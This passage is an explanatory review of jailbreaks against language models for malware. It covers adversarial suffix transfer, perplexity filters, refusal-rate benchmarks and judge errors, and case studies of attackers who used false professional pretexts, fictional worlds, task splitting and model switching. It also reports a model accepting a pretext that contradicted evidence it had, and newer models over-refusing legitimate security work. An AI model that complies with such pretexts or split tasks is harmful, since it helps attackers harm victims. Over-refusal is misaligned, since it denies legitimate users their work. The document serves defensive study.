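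The results for Llama 2 are harder to reconcile, because Zou's team reported 84% success on new requests with a suffix made for the 7B model. Part of the gap may come from how each team identified jailbreaks. Meade and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard, and they describe the earlier work's string-matching test as brittle. Chance also plays a large part in the search. Of three suffixes that Meade's team made using both Llama 2 models together, two produced no harmful answers from either model. A paper that reports only its best suffix can therefore make the method look much more reliable than it is.

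Models still differ widely in how vulnerable they are when the search has full access to them. In *AnchorRep* (2026), another paper about a defence, suffixes made directly on the target succeeded 77% of the time on a Mistral model but only 5% of the time on Llama 3 8B. If a search rarely succeeds on a model it can fully access, there is little reason to expect its suffixes to work on an unknown one.

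### Why text attacks can transfer at all

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why a suffix can transfer between models with different parameters and internal vectors. They distinguish attacks on the input, such as a text suffix, from attacks on a model's internal representation. Every model receives the same text, but each represents it differently.

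Their mathematical argument uses two networks whose outputs always match but which represent the input differently. The first computes $f(x) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(x)$, where $\boldsymbol{\phi}(x)$ is its internal vector and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ turn that vector into an output. Suppose $\boldsymbol{\phi}(x) = (2,1)$ and $\mathbf{w} = (1,0)$, so the output is 2. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, with the vector $(1,2)$ and the weights $(0,1)$, so its output is also 2.

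Any change to the input $x$ has the same effect on both outputs because the networks compute the same function, but the same change to their internal vectors can affect the outputs differently. Adding $(3,0)$ to the first network's vector gives $(5,1)$ and raises its output to 5. Adding $(3,0)$ to the second network's vector gives $(4,2)$, and its output is still 2. The proof extends this to networks whose representations differ by a random rotation. On average, the change in the second network's output is then about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large as the change in the first's, where $H$ is the number of entries in the vector, and it can be an increase or a decrease. For 4,096 entries, that is just over 1%.

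To test this on language models, the team optimised "soft prompts", vectors fed directly into a model in place of text. A soft prompt that jailbroke one model almost never worked on an independently developed one. Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama 3 model that the team had fine-tuned in different ways. The internal vectors of these versions had average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

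Gupta and colleagues also made text suffixes using pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tested them on 14 others without images. A single suffix's success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. Suffixes appeared to transfer better between models built on the same language model. None of the models were leading commercial systems.

The theory explains why a text suffix can transfer but doesn't predict whether a particular one will. In the proof, the networks agree on every input, while real models agree mostly on the kinds of text their training covered. A meaningless string is not one of those kinds of text, so two models that answer ordinary questions nearly identically may respond to it very differently. This would explain the wide spread in Gupta and colleagues' own results and the failures Meade and colleagues found.

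A small change to a model can stop suffixes from transferring if it is designed to interfere with them. *Snare* trains a small set of additional parameters for this purpose. Suffixes made on the original model almost never worked on the protected copy, and vice versa. The two versions share a design and most of their parameters, so similarity alone does not guarantee transfer.

### Tests on newer commercial models

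*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in June 2026, applied GCG to prompt injections against AI agents. The team generated strings on two open models with 4 billion parameters each, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and tried them without a new search on GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The strings did not transfer to GPT-5. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, such as sending an email, so a lenient judge could not have raised the figures.

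The same study compared GCG with a method in which a language model writes attacks in ordinary sentences and revises them based on the target's responses. On Qwen 3, the readable attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time and the GCG strings 24.1%. On GPT-5, the readable attacks succeeded about 5% of the time. The GPT-5 comparison is uneven because the readable attacks could adapt to GPT-5 itself, while the GCG strings came from other models. Attackers outside OpenAI face the same limitation, since they cannot access GPT-5's gradients.

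These results apply only loosely to requests for malware. A hidden instruction that gets an agent to send a harmless email tricks it about whose instructions to obey, but doesn't overcome a refusal to produce dangerous content. A string that fails at one task might still work at the other.

*SlotGCG* (2026), which describes a variation on GCG, claims strong transfer from Vicuna 7B to models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used the same 388 requests as the 2023 study and counted any harmful answer that was not a refusal as a success. The two papers do not directly conflict, because they tested different models and different kinds of attack. Neither tested the flagship models released during 2026, and the rate of suffix transfer to those models remains unknown.

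If a suffix fails on a commercial product, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't transfer, since a filter may have blocked it before it reached the model. Meade and colleagues largely left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their main analysis because they could not see which filters and system prompts were used with the models.

### Why odd strings are easier to filter

A suffix can be easy to notice because it looks so unlike normal writing. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) already observed that people could readily spot the meaningless word sequences used against text classifiers. A program can do the same by measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model:

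$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives each token in a sentence a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If it gives each token in a jumbled string a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 10,000. A provider can set a limit between the perplexity of normal prompts and that of such strings, then block or examine any prompt above it. The provider can do this without having seen the particular suffix before or knowing what the user wants.

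Suffixes can be fragile as well. Meade and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers found that many attacks stopped working after small changes to individual characters, and used this as a defence. A normal sentence usually keeps its meaning despite a few typing errors, but a suffix depends on particular tokens rather than meaning, and changing a character can replace those tokens.

Fluent jailbreaks avoid both problems because a role-play prompt or a polite appeal to authority has about the same perplexity as a legitimate request, and a typing error seldom changes its effect. Llama Guard 3 missed far more persuasion prompts than suffix prompts in Zhao and colleagues' tests. To stop a fluent jailbreak, a filter has to assess what the user is asking for, and it is difficult to tell a real novelist or penetration tester from an impostor.

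Perplexity filters also make mistakes, and these could be common in security work. Analysts paste in scrambled code from malware samples, encoded data, log files and long strings of random characters, all of which can have perplexity as high as an adversarial suffix. A strict limit would block some of these users, while a request for ransomware in plain English would pass the filter, and stopping it would depend on the model's own refusal.

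## Measuring refusal of malware requests

Studies of malware requests usually report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers measure it by collecting requests, often reworking them with jailbreaks, sending them to a model and having a judge label every answer. Choices at each step can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

### From requests to a rate

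Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) took all of these steps in MalwareBench, a test presented in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*. Experts on the team wrote 320 requests for malicious code, covering six kinds of goals, such as stealing information or knocking a service offline. Some requests were general, and others specified features.

The team then applied each of 11 jailbreak methods to every request, which produced 3,520 prompts. The methods include nested fictional scenes, ciphers, rarely used languages and the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues. The team left out adversarial suffixes because it used only methods that need no access to a model's internal calculations.

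Next, the team collected answers from 29 models with between 350 million and 671 billion parameters. Most of the commercial models dated from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the newest, dated from January 2025. A language model then judged whether each answer was a refusal, which scored 0, and rated the other answers from 1 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 4 (a detailed explanation with well-developed code that does what the user asked).

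The last step is a division:

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests refused}}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

According to the paper's abstract, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests on average and 39.92% of the jailbreak prompts.

The 39.92% refusal rate is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, in which the models refused 49.65% of the jailbreak prompts. Li and colleagues also report that jailbreaks lowered the average refusal rate from 70.56% to 51.50% for coding models and from 51.19% to 41.47% for general models. An average over both groups has to lie between 41.47% and 51.50%, as 49.65% does, so the 39.92% figure may come from a different set of answers. The jailbreaks clearly reduced refusals, by 11 percentage points if the 49.65% figure is right and by 21 if the 39.92% figure is.

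Individual models varied much more. OpenAI's o1-preview refused 77.29% of the jailbreak prompts, and a 15-billion-parameter WizardCoder model refused 20.51%. Newer models did not always refuse more. Meta's CodeLlama 70B refused 76.86%, while its later Llama 3.3 70B refused 39.96%. Li and colleagues hypothesize that Meta's engineers paid less attention to the model's own refusals once they had the Llama Guard classifier. GPT-4o refused 65.46% in one version and 54.19% in another labelled "nosafe". If that label means the provider had switched off a filter, some of the first version's apparent refusals came from the filter.

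### How much depends on the judge

Li and colleagues had three models judge the same answers and averaged their results to get the 49.65%. GPT-4o mini found far more refusals than the other two. To check the judges, three experts labelled 300 answers by hand, and the team counted each judge's false negatives and false positives. A false negative must be a compliant answer that the judge took for a refusal, since GPT-4o mini made many of these errors and reported the most refusals. Subtracting the false negatives from a judge's refusal count and adding the refusals it missed gives a rough correction.

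| Judge | Refusal rate found | Compliance mistaken for refusal | Refusal mistaken for compliance | Corrected refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.05% | 7.33% | 3.00% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.20% | 24.67% | 1.33% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.68% | 3.00% | 10.00% | 47.7% |

The correction reduces the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 22.5 percentage points to about 8. It assumes that the 300 answers were typical of the rest. The rate for plain requests would need a correction too, so the calculation does not show how much the jailbreaks reduced refusals. But it suggests that much of the disagreement came from errors by the judges, especially GPT-4o mini, rather than from answers that were hard to classify.

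Judges can also be better at recognising refusals than compliance. In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort 5,203 answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones, and two team members checked 269 of its labels. The paper reports an accuracy of 96.2%, but its counts show that only 237 of the 269 labels (88.1%) were correct. The higher figure comes from weighting the accuracy for each label by how often GPT-4 used that label rather than how often it was the right one.

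Most of GPT-4's errors were on unclear answers, such as meaningless fragments of code, 27 of which it labelled as harmful. It counted 65 refusals where the human checkers counted 60, so its refusal rate was nearly right. But it counted 195 harmful answers to their 171, so an attack success rate based on its labels would have been too high.

Some researchers use simpler judges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, describes a program that looks for apologies, statements of inability and references to policy in messages where the agent takes no action. It also counts answers blocked by the provider's content filter as refusals. Such a program costs little to run and is consistent, but it can miss a refusal phrased in unusual words. In one of its two tests, the study counted only refusals at the end of a failed attempt, and in the other it counted refusals anywhere in the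 attempt.

### Agreement between judges

A standard way to measure the reliability of labels is to have several judges label the same answers independently and calculate how far they agree beyond chance. The usual statistics are called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges each label half of 100 answers as refusals and agree on 90 answers. Chance alone would produce agreement on half of them, so

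$$\kappa = \frac{0.90-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.80$$

Now suppose the model rarely refuses, and each judge labels only five answers as refusals. If the judges again agree on 90 answers, they disagree on every answer that either of them labeled a refusal. Chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is about −0.05.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of malicious-code requests released between 2023 and 2025. None came with a kappa-type agreement statistic for its refusal labels. The paper also reports that no collection offers human labels for calibrating an AI judge. That seems too strong, since RMCBench and MalwareBench both include comparisons of their judges with human labels. But neither comparison shows how often the human labellers agreed with each other, so readers cannot tell how many of the answers were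 also hard for people to classify.

Kappa can mislead when one label is very common. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five AI models sorted 6,675 requests into those for code and those for knowledge. Four of the source collections consisted almost entirely of requests for code, and for these kappa was close to zero or slightly negative, even though average agreement was between 85.0% and 98.9%. Reporting both numbers avoids the problem. Across all the collections, kappa was 0.767, which is conventionally called substantial agreement. This measures how reliably the models sorted the requests, not how reliably refusals can be labeled. The provider of one of the five models blocked 123 of the requests that the model was supposed to label.

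### Requests in words, in code and over several messages

The form of a request affects the refusal rate even without an elaborate jailbreak. RMCBench, the 2024 test by Chen and colleagues, contains 473 requests. In 282 of them, the user describes the desired program in words. In the other 191, the user supplies malicious code and asks the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. The 11 models tested refused 28.71% of all requests on average.

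| Type of request | Average refusal rate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Description with an openly malicious term | 60.80% | 75.00% |
| Description without such a term | 28.43% | 35.29% |
| Description without such a term, plus a jailbreak | 36.18% | 56.00% |
| Completion of malicious code | 15.36% | 13.00% |
| Translation of malicious code | 7.29% | 4.40% |

The models refused about twice as often when a description contained a word such as "virus" or "attack" as when it only stated what the program should do. Adding a jailbreak raised the average refusal rate. The jailbreaks came from a public website, and many were written for ChatGPT. They reduced GPT-3.5's refusal rate from 22.55% to 4.00%, but made GPT-4 and five other models refuse more. Some larger models in Maple and colleagues' 2026 benchmark also refused more when a jailbreak was added.

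The low rates for code are less clear evidence of a weakness. Someone who already has a working malicious program gains little from having a model translate it, although a translation might help it run on other machines. Chen and colleagues also counted any code completion as harmful, even if the added code was harmless by itself, because it made the whole program work.

A user can also split a malicious task across several messages that each resemble an ordinary programming question. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) compared such conversations with single-message jailbreaks. Two models from 2024 refused less often when the task was split: GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45.0 percentage points lower, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's was 54.1 points lower.

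Failure is harder to define in these conversations. If the first two messages are harmless, the model should answer them. Zhou and colleagues therefore labelled each message by how malicious the conversation had become so far, and they argue that a model should refuse only once the malicious purpose is evident. A single refusal rate for the whole conversation doesn't show how early the model could have recognized that purpose or how much useful code it had already supplied.

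### Compliance and working malware

A model that doesn't refuse has not necessarily written malware. In MalwareBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, the small model CodeGen-Multi refused 42.95% of the jailbreak prompts and Qwen-Turbo refused 43.13%. Their average scores were 0.63 and 1.52, with refusals counted as 0. Dividing each score by the share of prompts the model answered gives the average quality of its answers:

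$$\frac{0.63}{1-0.4295} \approx 1.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.52}{1-0.4313} \approx 2.7$$

CodeGen-Multi and Qwen-Turbo had almost the same refusal rate but posed very different risks. CodeGen-Multi's answers were nearly all incoherent or irrelevant, while many of Qwen-Turbo's must have contained harmful detail. The quality scores are less reliable than the refusal labels. GPT-4o, the best of the three judges, exactly matched the experts' labels for only 67.67% of answers.

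Running the code gives a more direct result. JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test by Saha and colleagues that Young and Moody describe in their review, tested seven language models as coding agents, which can edit files and run programs. Its automated judge checks in turn whether the agent complied, the attack succeeded, the code was syntactically correct and the code ran. Given only a written request, the agents accepted 61% of the attacks on average, and 27% ran end to end. If both figures are shares of all attacks, more than half of the accepted ones did not produce a program that ran.

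The agents did more harm when they started from partly written malicious programs. Attacks succeeded about 71% of the time when the program was in a single file and about 75% when it was spread over several files. Of the multi-file results, 32% were ready to deploy. Saha and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model was inside an agent as when the same model was used without one. An agent can test its code and fix mistakes, which might account for some of the difference.

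One part of RedCode, a 2024 test by Guo and colleagues, gives agents 160 outlines of harmful functions from eight malware families. It measures harm by scanning the agents' code with VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. More capable models such as GPT-4 produced more sophisticated and effective malware. Antivirus programs can miss harmful code that is new to them, so a low detection rate could mean that the code was harmless or that it evaded detection.

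### Harmful text and harmful code

Young and Moody distinguish between asking a model to explain how a keylogger works and asking it to write one. They report that thirteen coding models refused almost all requests for harmful text but far fewer of the matching requests for harmful code. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. These figures come from their own unpublished companion study, so outsiders cannot yet check the requests, the judge or the results for each model.

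If the gap is real, an overall refusal rate depends on the mixture of requests. Let $w$ be the share of requests for text:

$$\text{overall rate} = w\,r_{\text{text}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{code}}$$

A model that refuses 95% of requests for text and 45% of requests for code would score 85% on a collection with 80% text requests but only 55% on one with 20% text requests, even though its behaviour is identical in both cases.

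The commercial chatbots in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* showed the opposite pattern. In that study, however, the requests for explanations asked for less, whereas Young and Moody describe their pairs as matched. Coding models may also be particularly weak here, since their training gives them much practice at writing whatever program the user describes. It is safest to report the two rates separately.

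### Comparing results from different tests

A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on the test. Zhou and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, on several collections of requests. It refused 12.9% of those in RMCBench, 20.5% in MoCHA, 77.3% in HarmBench and 97.2% in AdvBench, the collection that accompanied Zou and colleagues' work on adversarial suffixes. A developer could therefore cite a published test to claim that this model refuses nearly all malicious coding requests, or that it refuses hardly any.

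Part of the reason is size. The team counted only 36 coding requests in AdvBench, so 97.2% means 35 out of 36. Researchers do not even agree on which requests belong in such a test, since Young and Moody identified 129 requests for executable code in a version of the same collection. With larger sets, chance still matters. If a model's true refusal rate is 60%, the standard error for $n$ independent requests is

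$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

For MalwareBench's 320 plain requests, this is about 2.7 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between models means little. The 3,520 reworked requests, 11 for each plain one, are not independent, because all versions of a request have the same aim.

The larger problem is that the tests measure different things. CyberSecEval, a series of tests that Meta began in 2023, covers help with cyberattacks in general, not only writing malware. Scam2Prompt, from 2025, contains ordinary-looking programming requests that led models to include the addresses of known scam websites in their code. A developer who sends such a request has done nothing wrong, so the model should write safe code rather than refuse.

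| Test | Date | What the model receives | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 1 | 2023 | 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks | Compliance |
| RMCBench | 2024 | 473 descriptions or pieces of malicious code | Refusal, as labelled by GPT-4 |
| RedCode (malware part) | 2024 | 160 outlines of harmful functions | Harmful code that antivirus programs detect |
| MalwareBench | 2025 | 320 requests, plain and with 11 jailbreaks | Refusal and quality of the answer |
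| MoCHA | 2025 | Single messages and divided tasks | Refusal |
| JAWS-Bench | 2025 | 464 requests or partly written programs | Compliance, success, syntax and running code |
| Scam2Prompt | 2025 | 1,559 ordinary-looking requests | Scam addresses in the code |

Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable, and the Llama results strongly support this conclusion. Comparisons within one test are more informative because every model gets the same requests and the same judge, but a judge may make more mistakes with some models than with others. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate was 50.09% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 25.00% with GPT-4o, while o1-preview's rate differed by only about three points between the two judges.

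### Testing for over-refusal

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would have a perfect refusal rate on all of these tests. To detect this, a test needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a second rate:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

The program that refuses everything scores 100% on this measure too, but here that is the worst possible result. In 2024, CyberSecEval 2 introduced a measure of this kind for security, the False Refusal Rate, which records how often a model declines harmless security requests that look malicious. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless counterpart.

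Refusal rates for malicious and legitimate requests both matter. Suppose a service receives 1,000 security requests, of which 20 are malicious. Model A refuses 95% of malicious requests and 40% of legitimate ones, while model B refuses 85% and 5%. Model A would answer one malicious request and refuse 392 legitimate ones, while model B would answer three and refuse 49. Model B may be the better choice unless the two additional answers could do serious damage, but someone who saw only the refusal rates for malicious requests would choose A.

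Tests of ordinary programming ability are a poor way to check whether a model refuses legitimate security work, because standard programming exercises rarely look like malware. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on their malicious requests, which raised its average refusal rate on MoCHA from 49.0% to 79.8%. Its score on general programming tasks fell only from 80.1% to 79.3%, so the model could still program, but it might have begun to refuse penetration testers without any effect on this score.

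An over-refusal test depends on someone's decision about which requests are harmless. ASTRA, a 2025 collection of 1,995 malicious requests, includes many that mention penetration tests, compliance audits or security research. Each request comes with a written explanation of its malicious purpose, but the model does not see it. A legitimate penetration tester could send nearly the same request, and an over-refusal test would count a refusal as a mistake.

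### Results for newer models

Three papers from 2026 report refusals by newer models, but they tested agents on security or programming tasks and did not primarily measure requests for malware. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (June 2026) has results for eight models. In one set of results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13%. In another set, which also records whether the models recognised that they were working in a production environment (a system in real use), neither Claude model refused, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate ranged from 0% to 100%, so a general statement about how often it refuses security work would mean very little.

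In *MobileCybench* (September 2026), agents searched for software vulnerabilities, which is dual-use work. Provider safeguards interrupted 42 of 99 runs with Claude Opus 5, 24 of 96 with Claude Opus 4.8, and none with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the open-weight GLM-5.2. The Claude models ran in different agent software from the others, which may explain part of the difference. In 7 of the 42 interrupted Opus 5 runs, the agent still demonstrated a vulnerability.

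*Permission Denied* (August 2026), a study of coding agents in restricted computer environments, recorded 43 safeguard interventions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 39 for Claude Opus 5 and 16 for three other Claude models combined. Opus 5's refusals on cybersecurity grounds ended more trials than any other kind of intervention. All the Claude models in the study also refused a task about assembling proteins. If the tasks were legitimate, these were over-refusals, and a test of only malware requests would have missed them.

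None of these results updates MalwareBench's 60.93%, which comes from models available by early 2025. RMCBench's 28.71% comes from models from 2022 to 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their models and the safeguards around them. The 2026 results suggest that some newer systems block a considerable amount of security work, but they do not measure how often those systems would refuse a plain request for ransomware or how much a jailbreak would change that rate.

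## Malware made with chatbots by researchers and criminals

Some researchers have built malware with chatbots to find out whether someone could turn a model's answer into a working attack, and how much that person would already need to know. Refusal tests don't show either of these things. Security companies and AI developers have also investigated criminals and state-backed groups who used chatbots in real attacks. Neither kind of evidence gives a refusal rate, because researchers tend to publish demonstrations that worked, and investigators mainly see attackers who got far enough to leave traces.

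### Researchers' tests in 2023

In *An Attacker's Dream?* (2023), Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues tried to build seven kinds of malware and two attack tools with OpenAI's models. The team, led from Yokohama National University, chose simple programs of up to about 100 lines of code, such as ransomware and a keylogger, and more complex ones of up to about 400 lines. It used ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5; text-davinci-003, a related model that OpenAI offered on a web page for developers; and Auto-GPT, an open-source agent that split a goal into smaller tasks and wrote its own prompts for them.

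| System | Type of request | Tools for which the team received code |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Plain | 6 of 9 |
| ChatGPT | With one of five known jailbreaks | 3 to 9 of 9, depending on the jailbreak |
| text-davinci-003 | Plain | 9 of 9 |
| Auto-GPT | A general goal that only named the type of malware | 0 of 9 |
| Auto-GPT | A detailed goal that listed the program's functions | 9 of 9 |

ChatGPT refused plain requests for a tool for flooding a target with traffic, a program that runs inside another Windows process, and the keylogger. It also refused to write one of the worms, then wrote it when the team sent the same prompt again. The weakest jailbreak produced code for only three tools, half as many as the plain requests did. Auto-GPT accepted requests that ChatGPT had refused, although both used GPT-3.5. The team suspects that the role description Auto-GPT added to each goal worked like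 a jailbreak.

Auto-GPT failed when given general goals, which suggests that the user had to know what the malware should do. This was easy to find out for the simple programs, since the team listed their functions by asking ChatGPT what such malware usually does. For the complex programs, the team also drew on its own knowledge.

Almost all the code needed debugging, which took 25 to 42 minutes on average, depending on the system, and up to 90 minutes in the hardest case. The finished programs worked in the team's laboratory, and their average detection rate on VirusTotal was only 13%. Asking the models to disguise the code usually made detection more likely, because the models used simple methods that security companies already knew. The team shared its findings with OpenAI and Auto-GPT's developers before publishing them.

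Later in 2023, Trend Micro, a security company, tested whether GPT-3.5 could produce ready-to-use malware without human help. Its researchers asked for short scripts that each carried out one technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. All the scripts needed changes, from a corrected file path to new program logic, and 43% contained errors. In the end, 42% did what the researchers had asked, 10% did part of it and 48% failed. Scripts for gathering information about a computer succeeded 77% of the time, but those for evading defences only 20%.

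A program made from several such parts is even less reliable. If it needs five parts and each works with an independent probability of 0.42, the chance that all five work without repairs is

$$0.42^5 \approx 0.013$$

or about 1%. Someone therefore has to find and fix the faults, which is why Trend Micro thought the model would mostly help people who already understood how to make malware. But this protection weakens quickly as models improve. If each part works 95% of the time, the chance that all five work rises to about 77%.

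### A password stealer from a fictional world

In March 2025, Cato Networks announced that one of its researchers had obtained malware from several leading chatbots by describing an elaborate fictional world in which hacking was normal and giving the chatbots parts to play in it. According to Cato Networks' *2025 Cato CTRL Threat Report* (2025), DeepSeek, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT all helped to write a program that steals passwords saved in the Chrome browser. SecurityWeek's *New Jailbreak Technique Uses Fictional World to Manipulate AI* reports that the program worked against Chrome 133, and Cato Networks' *The rise of the zero-knowledge threat actor* (2025) states that the experiment took place in a controlled test environment.

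The phrase "zero-knowledge" overstates the result. Hackread's *Researchers Use AI Jailbreak on Top LLMs to Create Chrome Infostealer* quotes the company as saying that the researcher had no previous experience of coding malware, which doesn't rule out other programming experience. The researcher also worked in threat intelligence, so they probably knew what a password stealer has to do and could tell whether one was working. The demonstration suggests that someone who studies malware could learn to produce it with ordinary chatbots. It is much weaker evidence about a person with no security background, and it didn't involve getting the program onto a stranger's computer.

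### Intent is not visible in a request

Real attackers have often succeeded with much simpler stories. In November 2025, Google reported that some had posed as security researchers or as students in a capture-the-flag competition, where players break into systems set up for that purpose. One group, linked to China, asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the group had already broken into. Gemini declined, but it gave useful information when the group claimed to be taking part in a competition. The group kept using this pretext for several weeks, including when asking for help with phishing.

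These attackers had already compromised a system before they asked for help, so they were not beginners. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that the China-linked group also sought advice on web shells, small programs that give an attacker control of a web server. It also reports that an Iranian group posed as university students. Google took action against the China-linked group and strengthened its safeguards, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

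*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes a spying campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The operators relied heavily on a false profession, telling Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They then used Claude as an agent against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps.

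The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools instead of custom malware, so the campaign is little evidence of whether Claude would write new malware. Real testers use the same tools, which is why the pretext was convincing. Claude accepted the claim long enough for the campaign to start, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks.

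Conversations recovered from attackers show that a simple pretext may be enough to get a model's help. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, Cisco Talos analysed records that AI programs such as Claude Code and Cursor had left on users' computers. It found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Users often just claimed that they owned the equipment or were taking part in a competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. One person stored a claim of authorisation in the model's long-term memory so that it applied to every later session.

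Sometimes the conversation contained good reasons to doubt the user's claim. In one case, a user was building a system to send email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first described the plan as close to phishing because the recipients had no connection with the service named in the messages. It changed its assessment after the user said the recipients had once been members of his site. File names suggested that the addresses came from other companies, but the model dismissed the names as internal labels, an explanation the user had not offered. The case involved spam rather than malware, but it shows that a model can accept a pretext that contradicts information it already has.

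Other users were probably telling the truth. Cisco Talos found a detailed workspace for a private bug bounty, with lists of permitted and prohibited targets, and thought it seemed to belong to a legitimate researcher. In other cases its investigators could not tell whether the user had permission or had invented a story to persuade the model. They had records of whole projects, which is much more than a model has when it answers a single request.

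### Harmless parts can add up

A user can also avoid asking for anything that looks harmful by itself. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that seemed to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups, whose users wanted to develop a trojan for controlling other people's computers, programs that steal passwords, and ways of avoiding detection. The models refused direct requests, but the users obtained building blocks that the company described as "not inherently malicious". OpenAI banned the accounts.

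Every part can fit that description even if the finished program is malware, because legitimate software uses much of the same code. The harm comes from how someone combines the parts and where they run the program, and they can do both outside the chatbot.

Some attackers have automated this division of work. The custom software behind GTG-1002's campaign broke each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Cisco Talos describes a similar toolkit, Hephaestus, which could carry out an intrusion without human action, from the first search for information to lasting access. It divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with different roles, gave none of them the full objective, and used neutral language in their instructions. The operators broke into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the investigators found little or no sign that a model had refused.

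A simple calculation shows when splitting a task defeats a safeguard that judges each request separately. Suppose the safeguard stops an open request for malware 90% of the time, so that 10% get through. If the user makes ten requests instead and the safeguard stops each one with an independent probability of 5%, the chance that all ten get through is

$$(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If the model stops each part 25% of the time, the chance falls to about 6%, which is lower than for the open request. Splitting only works well if the parts look much more innocent than the whole, as parts of a program often do. In practice, the user can also reword a refused part. Even so, the large drops in refusal that Zhou and colleagues measured with MoCHA suggest that many parts do look innocent enough.

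The purpose of a task may become clear only after a model has helped with it. One user in the Cisco Talos study, who seemed to know little about programming, asked for a tool to test a home network's protection against floods of traffic, and the model wrote the basic software. It began to object when later messages showed that the user was connecting large numbers of other devices, apparently including nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The user insisted that these were his own virtual machines. The model kept objecting and could refuse to improve the tool, but he already had a copy of the basic version.

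### Refused users can switch models

When a model refuses, the user can try another one. Cisco Talos followed a Spanish-speaking attacker looking for vulnerabilities in small applications that run inside the Telegram messaging service. The first model objected, and the attacker argued with it for a long time before moving to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The resulting agent exploited flaws in real applications. In at least one case it copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, then prepared a withdrawal.

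Criminals also share advice about which model to try next. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim, who published a guide in March 2026 to getting malware from Claude Opus. For requests that Claude still refused, Trim recommended several other models and, as a last resort, an open-weight model with its restrictions removed. Renting a server powerful enough to run it would cost about $3 an hour.

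In June, Trim returned with an automated product for finding vulnerabilities in websites. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and an open-weight model, GLM-5, with 14 conventional scanning tools. The evidence that the product worked comes mostly from Trim, who was trying to build a reputation and attract business partners. So does the evidence for the March guide's claim that one of the jailbreaks succeeded 90% of the time. Maor reports no victims.

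Trim's product used Claude to investigate the most serious vulnerabilities and GLM-5 to write reports, even though Trim knew how to run a model without restrictions. If an unrestricted model had been just as good, Trim would have had little reason to keep working around Claude's refusals, so switching to one probably meant accepting worse results.

Buyers also risk being defrauded. *Cybercriminals increasingly exploit AI and language models to enhance attacks*, a 2025 Cisco Talos announcement carried by Zawya, describes growing criminal use of uncensored, jailbroken and purpose-built models. But TahawulTech, reporting on the same research, says many of the AI tools sold to criminals are scams by other criminals. A beginner may find it hard to tell a useful model from a fake one.

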